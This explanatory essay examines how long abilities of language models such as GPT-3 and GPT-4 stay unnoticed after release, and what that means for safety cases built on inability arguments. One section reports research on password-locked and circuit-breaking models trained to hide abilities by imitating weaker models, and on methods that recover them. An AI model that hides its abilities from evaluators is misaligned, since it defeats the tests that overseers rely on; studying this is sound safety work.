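# How long new abilities stay unnoticed after a language model is released

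## What is a discovery lag, and how is it dated?

A discovery lag is the time between the release of a language model and the date on which somebody finds that the model has a given ability. Lags exist because a model's abilities come from training and are not programmed one by one, so developers learn what it can do much as outsiders do, by testing it. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (Bowman, 2023) compares training a larger model to buying a mystery box, because the developer can be confident of getting valuable new abilities but can make few confident predictions about which ones. Some abilities are found on the day of release, and others months or years later, when the model is already used in products.

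### The models and the ways of working with them

A language model is a neural network, in effect a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Given a text, it assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. During the main training run, the developer feeds it enormous amounts of text and gradually adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. To write, software draws a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Researchers call this sampling.

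A base model has had only this training. It continues whatever text it receives, so it may respond to an instruction with more instructions. To get an answer, the user writes an unfinished text that the answer would naturally complete, such as Bowman's example, "The translation of 'cat' in French is". Such a text is called a prompt, though the word now covers any input that a user writes for a model.

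Most people use only chat-tuned models. To make one, the developer trains a base model further, on good answers that people have written or on people's ratings of the model's own answers, until it follows instructions and holds a conversation. Any further training, by the developer or anyone else, is called fine-tuning, and it changes the model's weights. Prompting does not change them. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist who experimented with OpenAI's GPT-3 in June 2020, stresses that this is true however much GPT-3 seems to learn from the examples in a prompt.

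A scaffold also leaves the model's weights unchanged. It is ordinary software around the model that gives it tools, memory or several attempts, and passes its outputs back to it. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, use the term "post-training enhancements" for all such improvements made after the main training run, from better prompts and scaffolds to tool use and selecting the best of several answers. They estimated from published results that most of the enhancements they surveyed raised test scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. A model can therefore become much more useful after its release at little extra cost.

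Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do. An ability is latent if the released weights already support it but ordinary use or testing does not bring it out.

### Why a failed test proves little

Gwern states the main difficulty in a heading: "Sampling Can Prove The Presence Of Knowledge But Not The Absence". A model that solves a hundred fresh problems can solve problems of that kind, but if it fails on all hundred, the fault may lie in the wording of the prompt, the number of worked examples or the settings that control random sampling. In Gwern's view, the important question is therefore whether any prompt works. Gwern found instances of this problem in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3. The paper reported a score below chance on a test called Word in Context, and better prompts later raised it above 70%. In translation from French to English, a prompt with ten worked examples did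 worse than one with none, apparently because the model treated the examples as a story to continue.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting an ability and possessing it. A model exhibits an ability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the ability if some reasonable prompt would make it do so, meaning a prompt that does not itself supply the ability. For translating single French words, asking the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting a French–English dictionary into the prompt is not. Testers can observe only what a model exhibits, so to show that it does not possess an ability, they would have to rule out every reasonable prompt.

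A model's full ability is rarely known in natural cases, so these researchers made artificial ones. They trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. Since they knew how well each model did with the password, they could measure how much of that performance a given method recovered without it. On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of it. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations. Poor demonstrations limited the recovery, however many were used. When the researchers had no demonstrations and could only mark answers right or wrong, they used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a good mark. It recovered most of the hidden programming ability but did worse on mathematics, because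 the locked model rarely produced a correct solution that the training could reward.

Other researchers then made hidden abilities harder to bring out by using circuit-breaking, a training technique that disrupts a model's internal processing on chosen inputs. Prompting still revealed the hidden knowledge on multiple-choice questions, but directly manipulating the model's internal activations did not. On programming tasks, prompting failed too. Fine-tuning brought out the hidden abilities, as did training the model not to refuse.

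These locks are artificial, and Greenblatt and colleagues warn that abilities hidden by accident may be harder to recover. With both kinds, though, some methods find abilities that others miss, so the date of a discovery depends partly on which methods people had tried by then.

Sometimes a model's written answers don't reveal an ability it has. *Latent Introspection* (2026) describes experiments, mainly on Qwen-32B, in which researchers planted a concept in the model's internal activations. Signs that the model could detect the planted concept appeared in its word probabilities but not in its text. The researchers do not claim that such cases are common.

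More effort does not remove the asymmetry altogether. Mahran (2026) argues formally in *What Lies Beyond Perception* that a model that draws finer distinctions than its evaluator can always answer as if it drew fewer. A model that draws coarser distinctions must give the same answer to two inputs that the evaluator can tell apart, and thorough testing exposes this. A pass therefore sets a lower bound on the model's ability to draw distinctions, but not an upper bound. The proof covers only this ability, which is necessary for a task but not sufficient.

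### What rests on the date of a test

The asymmetry matters because developers rely on failed tests to support what the safety literature calls an inability argument, the claim that a model is safe to deploy because it cannot do some specified dangerous thing. Such an argument is usually part of a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system's risk is acceptable. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses one in its sketch of a case for a leading system of the day. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues observe in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) that developers at the time largely relied on inability arguments, openly or implicitly.

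*Safety Cases* (2024) lays out the steps of an argument that an AI system is unable to cause a catastrophe. A team of testers lists the ways people could cause a catastrophe with the system, or the system could cause one by itself. The team then designs proxy tasks, which are harmless stand-ins chosen so that a system that fails them should be unable to do the real thing. Finally, the system must fail these tasks even after fine-tuning meant to bring the ability out. All of this can be true on the day of the tests, but the argument also assumes that the system will keep failing for as long as it is in use. *Safety Cases* acknowledges that testers will probably not find the best scaffold for a given task, and that past advances in scaffolding have increased what models can do.

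The same work offers two remedies. Developers can demonstrate a margin of safety by showing that the system also fails at much easier versions of the task. Or they can watch for progress in scaffolding and withdraw the system if it becomes dangerous, but this works only while they control the weights, because people can copy public weights and developers cannot recall them. In their template, which deals with cyberattacks, Goemans and colleagues ask for evidence that the tests did not under-elicit the model. They suggest that evaluators check public leaderboards for enhancements others are using, and they require the developer to revise the case when monitoring reveals novel risks.

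The right size for the margin, and how often to test a model again, depend on how long abilities tend to stay hidden. This figure cannot be derived from theory. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluators cannot establish upper bounds on ability within the current paradigm, and Bowman knows of no procedure that would rule out a surprise like the late discovery of step-by-step reasoning in GPT-3. The remaining evidence comes from past cases that can be dated.

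### Where the clock starts and stops

A model's release date could plausibly be the day the developer announces it, the day some outsiders get access, or the day everyone does. The choice matters for GPT-3. OpenAI announced it in May 2020, *On pitfalls (and advantages) of sophisticated large language models* (2023) gives 11 June 2020 as its initial release, and Gwern was using a trial version of OpenAI's programming interface that same month. In June 2021, Gwern was still advising readers without access to wait for it or use a smaller model.

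By default, the lag is measured from the date when outsiders who are free to publish what they find first get access to the exact model version. Access for testers under confidentiality agreements doesn't count. Measuring from the earlier announcement date would include weeks in which no outsider could have found anything. If the lag were measured from general access instead, some abilities would be found before the start date.

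The end date of the lag is harder to choose, because a discovery can become public in two ways. The first public showing is the earliest dated post, paper or demonstration in which the model displays the ability. The first measured result is the earliest published test that scores the ability on a set of tasks with a stated method. Bowman argues that a single success is weak evidence of a general ability, since the model may have memorised that example and the person who posted it may have picked the best of many outputs. A measured result is better evidence, but it arrives later, partly because people take time to write and publish. The default rule is therefore to report both dates.

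Both dates will tend to be too late. Someone may have noticed the ability earlier in private, or described it in a post that searches no longer find. For measured results, the evaluation date is also often missing. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) identified 18,574 papers that evaluate language models, and only 18.4% of those they could examine in full text state when the evaluation took place. For the rest, the publication date has to be used instead, which can only lengthen the measured lag.

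Other sources may count a lag between different dates, so their figures need checking before they are compared. Matuschak's online note *Chain-of-thought reasoning* gives a lag of 19 months for one GPT-3 ability, counted from one paper to another. Bowman, counting from broad public deployment, gives "several months" for the same ability.

### The case record

Every case record uses the same format. The table shows an example for an invented model called Heron, whose users find that it can solve cryptic crossword clues.

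| Field | Entry for Heron |
|---|---|
| Ability and success threshold | Solves cryptic crossword clues: at least 40% of 200 clues that are newer than its training data |
| Exact model version | Heron, weights of March 2022 |
| Release date | First outside access 10 March 2022 (announcement 10 January, general access 10 September) |
| First public showing | 10 May 2022: a user posts nine solved clues |
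| First measured result | 10 November 2022: a paper reports 46% on 200 clues |
| Finder | A hobbyist (showing); a university group (measured result) |
| Method | A prompt with five worked clues |
| Did the developer already report the ability? | No |

Under the default rule, Heron's lag is two months to the first public showing and eight months to the first measured result. Counted from the announcement, the lags are four and ten months. Counted from general access, they are minus four and two months. The lag for one ability in one model can therefore range from minus four to ten months, depending on which events are used, even when nobody disputes the facts.

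Some of the fields prevent particular mistakes. Without a threshold, "can solve crosswords" might be true in May by one reader's standard and false in November by another's. The method shows whether the developer's testers could have done the same thing on the day of release. Papers often describe it incompletely. Gringras and Salahshoor found that only 21.2% of full-text articles on reasoning models, which can work through a problem at length before they answer, disclose whether that feature was on. The last field matters because a developer may have reported the ability at launch. If so, a user's post six months later shows when the ability was publicized, not when it was discovered.

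### Same name, different weights

A case counts only if the weights on the day of discovery are the weights of the day of release. Mahran draws the same line for one way of describing a model: if the bare model is the thing under study, then a prompt, a scaffold or the result from a tool is a further input to it, while fine-tuning yields a different agent. A new prompt or scaffold can therefore supply a discovery date for the original model, and a fine-tuned copy cannot. The rule is strict. It throws out some abilities that were very likely there all along, as the password experiments suggest when a single demonstration restores most of the performance. (Whether a method reveals an ability or adds it is a separate question, and one that scaffolds raise as well.)

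The rule is hard to apply because one product name can cover several sets of weights. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% in March to 51% in June, while GPT-3.5 did much better in June. Someone who first tried this task on GPT-3.5 in June could easily have reported a skill that had gone unnoticed since the spring, when in fact the model had changed.

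That is a false lag, and Heron can show how one gets into a record. Suppose the company put retrained weights behind the name on 10 October 2022, and the university group identified the model only as "Heron" in its paper. The 46% would then belong to a model that was one month old. The record for the March version would keep the May showing and its two-month lag, but the field for the measured result would go back to blank. The October version would get its own record. Without the May post, the mistake would have been worse, because an ability that was perhaps one month old would have been recorded as unnoticed for eight months.

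Anyone can check whether a model with public weights has changed by comparing the files. For a model that runs on the developer's servers, outsiders have to rely on the version name, and the provider can point some names at updated versions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under such a name, two months apart. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed between the two tests.

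A model name that includes a date should be more reliable than one that doesn't, but one report suggests that even a dated version can change. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes an effect that the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o produced in all eight runs in May 2026 and in none of eight identical runs that June. The researchers checked that they had called the same version and concluded that only an unannounced update could explain the difference. They inferred this from a single case, and an exact zero in every June run could also come from a fault in the test software. A dated name is still the best available evidence that a closed model has stayed the same, but it isn't proof.

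Testing the wrong version of a model can also make an ability look absent. According to Gwern, Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis tried to find questions that GPT-3 would get wrong by testing many on AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game. The game ran on a fine-tuned version of GPT-3 and, for custom prompts, took its first reply from the older GPT-2. Douglas Summers-Stay later put the failed questions to GPT-3 itself, and it solved half of them.

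## How long did GPT-3's abilities go unnoticed?

OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. The model had 175 billion weights, ten times as many as any earlier language model that uses all its weights at once. The researchers tested it by prompting, without fine-tuning, and usually put some worked examples in the prompt. They reported strong results on many tasks and named others on which it still did poorly. Their paper is the baseline for every GPT-3 case, because the last field of a case record states whether the developer had already reported the ability.

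GPT-3's poetry is a famous case, but it did not go unnoticed at release, because the appendix to OpenAI's paper already contained poems. Gwern later published a large collection of GPT-3 poetry, written from June 2020 onwards, and estimated how much output a person has to discard. Gwern read 50 to 100 poems to select one with GPT-2, but only three to five with GPT-3 and a well-adjusted prompt. On that estimate, the published poems were not rare lucky samples.

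The lags below start on 11 June 2020, when outsiders first got access to GPT-3 through OpenAI's API. They are for the original model, called davinci in the API, unless another version is named.

### Web code, commas and French

Of GPT-3's well-documented abilities, writing web code was found the fastest, with the first public demonstration about one month after release. In July 2020, Sharif Shameem showed GPT-3 writing JSX, a notation for the visible parts of a web page, from plain descriptions. One description asked for five buttons, each with a random colour and a number from one to ten. Others asked for a simple to-do list or a balance that the user could raise and lower. According to Gwern, the code often worked or needed only minor repairs.

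It is less clear whether OpenAI had already reported this ability. Its API page demonstrated code completion and a command line that took instructions in English, so outsiders knew that GPT-3 could produce some code. Shameem found the narrower ability to produce a working piece of a web page from a description.

GPT-3 did much worse on a scored test a year later. In July 2021 OpenAI introduced Codex, a GPT model fine-tuned on code, and reported that GPT-3 solved none of the 164 Python problems in its new test, while Codex solved 28.8%. This is compatible with the July 2020 posts, because a Python function that must pass automatic checks leaves less room for error than a short page layout. The posts support an entry that reads "writes simple web components, often with small errors", but not one that reads "writes code".

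Users also found that GPT-3 did arithmetic much better when they wrote numbers with commas. Commas help because software splits text into pieces called tokens before the model receives it. The software splits long numbers at irregular points, so digits with the same place value don't line up from one number to the next. A comma after every third digit makes the splits more regular. Gwern calls the improvement enormous but gives no score. Users discovered it in the summer of 2020, so it went unnoticed for three months at most.

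OpenAI's paper had also reported GPT-3's arithmetic scores, which were 100% on two-digit addition and about 9% on five-digit addition. Users therefore discovered a higher level of a known ability, and the lag depends on which level counts as success. There was no lag for two-digit addition, and a lag of weeks for the level GPT-3 reached only when the numbers were written with commas.

The delay was longer for translation. In February 2021, eight months after release, Reynolds and McDonell published the prompt without examples that beat OpenAI's ten-example prompt at translating from French to English. It consisted of the word "French" and a colon before the sentence, then "English" and a colon for the model to continue. Anyone with access could have typed it on the first day. The researchers published their scores with the prompt, so the first public demonstration and the first measured result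 have the same date.

### Step-by-step reasoning

The best-known discovery about GPT-3 also began with arithmetic. OpenAI's paper reported 29.2% accuracy on two-digit multiplication, in tests where the model had to answer immediately. If a prompt leads the model to write out the intermediate steps, it reads each step before writing the next, so the text serves as working memory.

Gwern's *NN Inner Monologue* explains the gain with a calculation. Suppose a problem takes *n* steps and the model gets each one right with probability *P*. An error at any step makes the answer wrong, so the chance of a correct answer is *P*ⁿ. With five steps, raising *P* from 90% to 99% raises that chance from 59% to 95%. Making the steps smaller and more explicit raises *P*. Gwern suggests that getting the same improvement by enlarging the model could require more than ten times the scale.

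Gwern guesses that GPT-3 didn't show its working unprompted because people rarely write that way, so a model that imitates ordinary text goes straight to an answer. If that is right, the ability would have stayed hidden under ordinary prompts until someone asked for the steps.

#### July 2020: players and early users

According to Gwern, early users of OpenAI's interface and players of the text-adventure game AI Dungeon discovered in July 2020, within weeks of GPT-3's release, that the model could solve problems by working through them aloud. Dragon, the version of GPT-3 that AI Dungeon offered to paying players, failed most multiplication problems when players asked them directly, but it could solve them in a fictional conversation where a character talked through the steps.

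Some of the evidence comes from 4chan, an anonymous message board. The *'inner monologue (AI)' directory*, a list of sources on Gwern's website, includes three 4chan items from 2020. In one, a player gets Lilly, a character from the visual novel *Katawa Shoujo*, to do arithmetic. In another, the character is Holo, the "Wise Wolf". The entries give only the year, but the list runs from newest to oldest, and they appear below two tweets of 17 July 2020 by the user kleptid. One of those tweets describes teaching GPT-3 to try possible answers one at a time and check each. If the order of the list is reliable, the 4chan items are no later than 17 July, five weeks after release.

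The headline of Reisner's April 2026 article in The Atlantic, *How 4chan Gamers Accidentally Invented AI Reasoning*, credits the gamers. Gwern credits both the gamers and the users of OpenAI's interface. This matters because the gamers were using AI Dungeon, which ran on a fine-tuned copy of GPT-3. Under the strict rule, the July date for davinci therefore rests on Gwern's statement that interface users found the trick in the same month. Gwern followed these discussions at the time, but is not a neutral witness, having promoted the finding early and complained since that academics keep rediscovering it.

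A post on LessWrong, a discussion forum, took the idea further that summer. Its author wanted GPT-3 to add a list of numbers by recursion, which means handling the first number and then applying the same procedure to the rest. Working in AI Dungeon, the author first had the model describe the procedure. It explained one step badly but recovered after another prompt. The author then ran two separate conversations, one to pick out the first number and one to keep the running total. The model managed simple additions but struggled with large ones.

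The comments on the post show how hard such evidence was to judge. One reader warned that the most impressive demonstrations would tend to be those where the person's contribution to the prompt was hardest to see, though this reader saw only a little of that in the post. Another pasted the opening question into the game and got a confused reply. The author answered that users had to keep correcting the model, and that the question was not simply whether it worked.

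#### Late 2020 to May 2022: names and scores

The directory lists a score of 69% that Brockman got with GPT-3 on Word in Context before the end of 2020, within seven months of the model's release. OpenAI had reported a score just below chance on this test of word meanings. Judging by the result's title, Brockman's method had GPT-3 clarify the question before answering, and the directory files it with other examples of inner monologue. The result didn't involve arithmetic or appear as a research paper, but it measured the performance of a closely related technique.

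Reynolds and McDonell came closer to the later academic version. Their February 2021 paper discussed prompts that tell the model to split a problem into steps, including a general-purpose sentence. They illustrated the idea with examples but did not test it on a standard reasoning benchmark.

In November 2021 Nye and colleagues published their paper on "scratchpads", the intermediate computations that a model writes down before its answer. *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), a survey, places this work before chain-of-thought prompting and notes its focus on computer programs. Nye and colleagues tried the method both with fine-tuning and with examples in a prompt. They used Google's models, the largest of which had 137 billion weights, so their paper does not establish when people first noticed this ability in GPT-3.

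*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gave the technique its lasting name in January 2022. A chain-of-thought prompt includes example questions and answers, as an ordinary prompt with examples does, but adds the reasoning between each question and its answer. One example asks how many tennis balls Roger has after buying some more, and the reasoning begins by stating that he started with five. With eight such examples in its prompt, PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, set a new record on GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems. It beat a fine-tuned GPT-3 assisted by a second model trained to check answers.

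In May 2022, *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, 2022) reported that the examples were not necessary. Adding the same sentence, "Let's think step by step", before each answer raised scores on arithmetic, symbolic puzzles such as joining the last letters of words, and other logical tasks. Kojima took this as a hint that simple prompts might bring out other broad abilities that nobody had yet studied.

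| Source | Model | Test | Direct answer | With steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | text-davinci-002 | GSM8K | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| Wei and colleagues | PaLM, 540 billion weights | GSM8K | 17.9% | 56.9% |
| Kojima | text-davinci-002 | GSM8K | 10.4% | 40.7% |
| Kojima | text-davinci-002 | MultiArith | 17.7% | 78.7% |

The rows for Wei and colleagues compare two prompts with worked examples, and Kojima's compare two without any. In every row, changing the prompt more than doubled the score, with no change to the model's weights. On MultiArith, an older set of arithmetic word problems, the score more than quadrupled.

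#### One month or twenty?

GPT-3's step-by-step reasoning was first shown publicly one to two months after the model's release. Wei and colleagues' paper, the best-known measured result, came about twenty months after the release. The length of the lag therefore depends on which event marks its end.

Matuschak uses the long figure, by which a powerful technique lay undiscovered for a year and a half, to argue that reliable evaluation before public release may be impossible. The short figure supports a similar worry, because players found in a few weeks what OpenAI's paper had missed. But the danger is different if the short figure is right, because hobbyists were using the technique openly for most of that year and a half while the research literature had no scores for it. A developer could have learned of it from game forums in July 2020, but would have had to wait until 2022 to read about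 it in a paper.

Part of the further delay came from the choice of test. OpenAI released GSM8K in October 2021, so nobody could have reported a score on it in GPT-3's first sixteen months. But MultiArith was available from the start, so a researcher with access to GPT-3 could have run Kojima's experiment on it in the summer of 2020.

The records for the four cases look like this:

| Field | Web components | Arithmetic with commas | French to English | Step-by-step reasoning |
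|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability and threshold | Simple components that work with at most small repairs | Clearly better than with plain digits | Better than OpenAI's ten-example prompt | Clearly better than with a direct answer |
| First public showing | July 2020 | Summer 2020 | February 2021 | July 2020 |
| Lag to showing | About 1 month | At most 3 months | 8 months | 1 to 2 months |
| First measured result | Blank; 0% on harder Python problems in July 2021 | Blank | February 2021 | January 2022 by the usual account |
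| Lag to measured result | Blank | Blank | 8 months | About 20 months |
| Finder | Sharif Shameem | Early users | Reynolds and McDonell | AI Dungeon players and interface users |
| Method | Description in the prompt | Number format | Simpler prompt | Dialogue or prompt that asks for steps |
| Did the developer already report it? | In part | At a lower level | At a lower level | No |

The words "by the usual account" in the last column are there because the measured result may belong to a different model.

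### Several models called GPT-3

OpenAI kept using the name GPT-3 for new sets of weights. In January 2022 it switched the default in its interface to the InstructGPT models, which it had tuned to follow instructions. It added text-davinci-002 in March 2022 and text-davinci-003 that November. It built both on code-davinci-002, a separate base model trained extensively on code, rather than on the original davinci. Papers often called all of these models GPT-3.

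This affects the scores for step-by-step reasoning. The GPT-3 row for Wei and colleagues gives scores for text-davinci-002, which came out two months after the first version of their paper, and Google didn't announce PaLM until April. Wei and colleagues therefore probably added the figures people now quote when they revised the paper. The January date applies to the method and its earliest results.

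Kojima's main scores also come from text-davinci-002, which was about ten weeks old at the time. Kojima also tested the original GPT-3 series, and its largest model, davinci, improved with the added sentence too, although it remained much weaker than text-davinci-002. This gives a firm measured result for davinci in May 2022, 23 months after its release. The lag for davinci may be shorter if Brockman's 2020 score on a test of word meanings counts.

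The correction is larger for analogical reasoning. In December 2022, Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or beat university students on most of a set of analogy problems. Some problems were grids of digits with one cell missing, modelled on a common intelligence test, and others used strings of letters, pairs of words or short stories. Counting from June 2020 gives a lag of 30 months, but the main results came from text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had released three weeks before the paper appeared.

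The delay shrinks less for time-series forecasting. Gruver and colleagues showed in October 2023 that GPT-3 could continue a series of measurements about as well as specialised forecasting models, and sometimes better, with no training on the data. They wrote the numbers as text, with spaces between the digits so that each digit became its own token, and commas between the time steps. The model predicted the series by continuing the text, and they drew many continuations to get a range of possible futures. The GPT-3 model was again text-davinci-003, which was then ten months old.

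| Ability | Version tested | Lag counted from June 2020 | Lag counted from that version's release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning without examples (Kojima's main scores) | text-davinci-002 | 23 months | 10 weeks |
| Analogies (Webb and colleagues) | text-davinci-003 | 30 months | 3 weeks |
| Time-series forecasting (Gruver and colleagues) | text-davinci-003 | 40 months | 10 months |

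The lags for step-by-step reasoning and analogies are only weeks when measured from the release of the version tested. The lag for forecasting is still most of a year, and the result depended on a formatting trick closely related to the commas used in 2020. Gwern's collection mentions that the original GPT-3 could do regression, the fitting of a numerical relationship to data, on toy datasets. This was an early hint, but it is too different from forecasting to count as the first demonstration.

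Davinci may have had the later abilities, but the published headline results don't show how long they went unnoticed in that model. Outsiders can no longer run the missing tests, because OpenAI withdrew davinci and its numbered successors from the interface in January 2024.

### The Marcus and Davis tests

Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis collected GPT-3's failures in the summer of 2020, while enthusiasts were posting its successes. That August, they argued in *MIT Technology Review* that GPT-3 was a fluent "bloviator" with a poor grasp of the world. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, their paper, lists all 157 tests behind the article. OpenAI had refused them access, so Douglas Summers-Stay ran the tests for them. Marcus and Davis judged 71 of GPT-3's continuations to be successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed.

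These counts can't serve as a score, and Marcus and Davis call them "essentially meaningless". They wrote the questions to be hard. They also tried them first on AI Dungeon and dropped every question that the game answered reasonably, without recording how many. Some of the remaining questions were near duplicates. The screening explains Gwern's remark that GPT-3 solved half of the questions that had failed on AI Dungeon. GPT-3 succeeded on 71 of the 157, or 45%.

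Gwern replied to such lists that the tester was usually at fault. The prompt might be badly written or have too few examples, or the sampling settings might be wrong. Gwern compared this to giving an intelligence test to a child who dislikes the examiner, and who can easily do badly on purpose but is unlikely to do well by accident. If GPT-3 answered nonsense questions as though they made sense, the user could tell it in the prompt to reject them. The objection is fair, but a defender can apply it to any failure, so it needs evidence that the same model succeeds on the same question under better conditions.

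The published tests contain some evidence of this kind. Summers-Stay ran nearly every prompt twice, once with the temperature, which controls the randomness of word choice, set to zero so that GPT-3 always produced its most probable continuation, and once with his own preferred settings, which allowed more variety. The first 45 tests, mainly on everyday biological and physical reasoning, contain 22 such pairs and one unpaired test. Marcus and Davis marked 14 of the 23 continuations produced at temperature zero as successes, compared with 2 of the 22 produced at the more varied settings.

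That is a very large difference for one model on the same questions, but the way the test was run may explain some of it. Each setting got only one attempt per prompt, the varied continuations often ran on into new mistakes, and the screening on AI Dungeon may have removed questions that GPT-3 handled well under varied sampling. Still, a tester who used only the varied settings would have formed a much lower opinion of GPT-3.

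GPT-3 failed 22 of these 45 tests outright, but in eight of those cases it succeeded at the other setting. Asked about a child whose mother was in Barcelona at the birth and whose father was in Tokyo, it put the birth in Tokyo at one setting and in Barcelona at the other. With varied sampling, it failed tests about eating soup with a fork or a pair of eyeglasses, reaching flour under potatoes, and stirring lemonade with a cigarette or a paper napkin, but it gave acceptable continuations for all of these at temperature zero. In one case, about a dining table too wide for the doorway, it failed at temperature zero by sawing the door in half but succeeded with varied sampling by taking the table apart.

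The other 14 failures stood, because seven prompts failed at both settings. Two of the seven were versions of the same question, in which somebody adds a little grape juice to cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued as though the grape juice were poisonous. Marcus and Davis added a word missing from the first version and ran the test again, but the better-written prompt did not help here. The other five prompts were about soup with a napkin, soup with a plate, flour soaked by rain, flour with a lost hat on top and flour covered in detergent.

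The eight reversals support Gwern's point about settings. They are little evidence on whether better wording would have made the remaining prompts succeed, because the wording stayed the same within each pair. For the seven prompts that failed twice, davinci's entry should be "not shown". A later success by text-davinci-003 would be recorded for that model and would not change davinci's entry.

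## How long did abilities go unnoticed in models released in 2023 and 2024?

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Many more people could try it in its first weeks than could try GPT-3 in the same period after its release, yet researchers were still reporting new abilities a year later.

These discoveries fall into two kinds. An under-scored ability is one that somebody had already measured in the model, but for which a better method later produced a higher score. An untested ability is one for which nobody had published a score. The difference matters for inability arguments because a developer can ask whether a low score came from a poor test only if they tested the ability in the first place.

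In every case below except author identification, the earliest dated evidence of the ability is the paper that measured it, so the first public showing and the first measured result have the same date.

### Abilities that testers had scored too low

#### Competition mathematics

MATH is a collection of difficult problems from mathematics competitions. GPT-4 by itself solved 42.2% of them. In August 2023, Zhou, Wang and colleagues reported 84.3% for GPT-4 Code Interpreter in *Solving Challenging Math Word Problems Using GPT-4 Code Interpreter with Code-based Self-Verification*. Code Interpreter was a version of GPT-4 in ChatGPT that could write Python code, run it and read the output.

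Much of this difference comes from the tool. Code Interpreter solved 69.7% of the problems with an ordinary prompt, so 69.7% is the right baseline for this version. The paper's headline comparison starts from 53.9%, the best earlier result for GPT-4 without the tool, which makes the gain look twice as large.

Zhou and colleagues got the remaining 14.6 points in two steps. They first added an instruction to verify the answer with code. If the check failed, the model revised its solution and checked again. This raised the score to 73.5%. When they asked the model to check its answer in words, the score stayed at about 69%, so checking without running code was not enough to raise it.

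They then drew 16 solutions to each problem and held a weighted vote. The score of a candidate answer *a* is

S(*a*) = *w*ₜ*n*ₜ(*a*) + *w*ᵤ*n*ᵤ(*a*) + *w*ғ*n*ғ(*a*)

where the three *n* terms count the solutions that gave the answer *a* and whose checks passed, were inconclusive or failed. The weights *w* normally decrease in the same order. If all three are equal, the formula gives an ordinary majority vote. Suppose the weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.2. Three solutions give the answer 12 but fail their checks, and two give 15 and pass. The answer 12 would win a simple vote, but here it scores 0.6 and 15 scores 2. The weighting helps because a passed check was good evidence: about 96% of the answers that passed were correct.

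The vote supplied almost 11 of the 14.6 points. It also needs software outside the model, so it is unclear whether the method reveals an ability or adds one. The same question comes up again with the ARC-AGI puzzles.

The start date of the lag is uncertain too. OpenAI announced Code Interpreter in March 2023, let a limited group try it that spring and opened it to all paying ChatGPT users in July. The lag is between one and five months, depending on whether the model's weights stayed the same from spring to summer.

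#### Medical exam questions

The medical case is unusual because the testers knew that their first score was probably too low. Soon after GPT-4's release, a group mostly from Microsoft tested it on medical exams, using deliberately simple prompts to show what it could do without special effort. With the same five worked examples in every prompt, GPT-4 answered 81.4% of the questions correctly in MedQA, which imitates the United States medical licensing exam. Google's Med-PaLM 2, fine-tuned for medicine, reached 86.5%. In the summer of 2023, a reader could reasonably have concluded from these scores that a general model needed medical training to compete.

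That November, several members of the same group showed that it did not. Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, raised GPT-4's score to 90.2% with a procedure they called Medprompt, which almost halved the number of wrong answers. It works as follows:

1. GPT-4 answers the questions in a training set and writes out its reasoning. The software keeps the reasoning only where the final answer is correct.
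2. For each new question, the software finds the five most similar training questions and puts them in the prompt, together with GPT-4's own reasoning.
3. GPT-4 answers the new question five times, with the answer options in a different order each time, and the most frequent answer wins.

The shuffling in the last step corrects for GPT-4's tendency to favor answer options in certain positions. The written reasoning added the most, 3.4 percentage points, although each part's contribution depends on the order in which the researchers added them. GPT-4 also did better with examples of its own reasoning than with reasoning written by clinicians, scoring 86.9% rather than 83.8% in a simpler setup without voting.

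Medprompt does not change the model's weights. *From Medprompt to o1* (2024), a later study of such methods, classes it as a way to steer a model at run time. Most of its techniques also predate GPT-4. Chain-of-thought prompting dates from January 2022, and the *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory* lists a paper from the same year on voting among several sampled answers. A tester could have built something close to Medprompt in the first week after GPT-4's release.

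A procedure with this many adjustable parts could have been fitted to the test questions, so Nori and colleagues set aside a fifth of each dataset until the end. GPT-4 averaged 91.3% on those questions and 90.6% on the rest, so overfitting is unlikely. They could not rule out that some exam questions had been in GPT-4's training data, but that would affect the scores both before and after.

Earlier tests had apparently underestimated GPT-4's ability on multiple-choice exams in general, not just medical ones. On exams in other subjects, including law, accounting and philosophy, the same procedure beat a plain prompt by an average of 7.3 points, compared with 7.1 points on the medical sets.

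The lag was eight months if the researchers used the original March version of GPT-4, and about five if they used the version OpenAI released in June. The version they used is unconfirmed, so the lag should be recorded as at most eight months.

#### Finding objects in pictures

The case with the shortest delay also had the largest change in score. OpenAI began releasing GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, to ChatGPT users in late September 2023. Early testers found that it could describe pictures well but could barely locate objects in them. When they asked for the coordinates of a dog, for example, it gave the wrong numbers.

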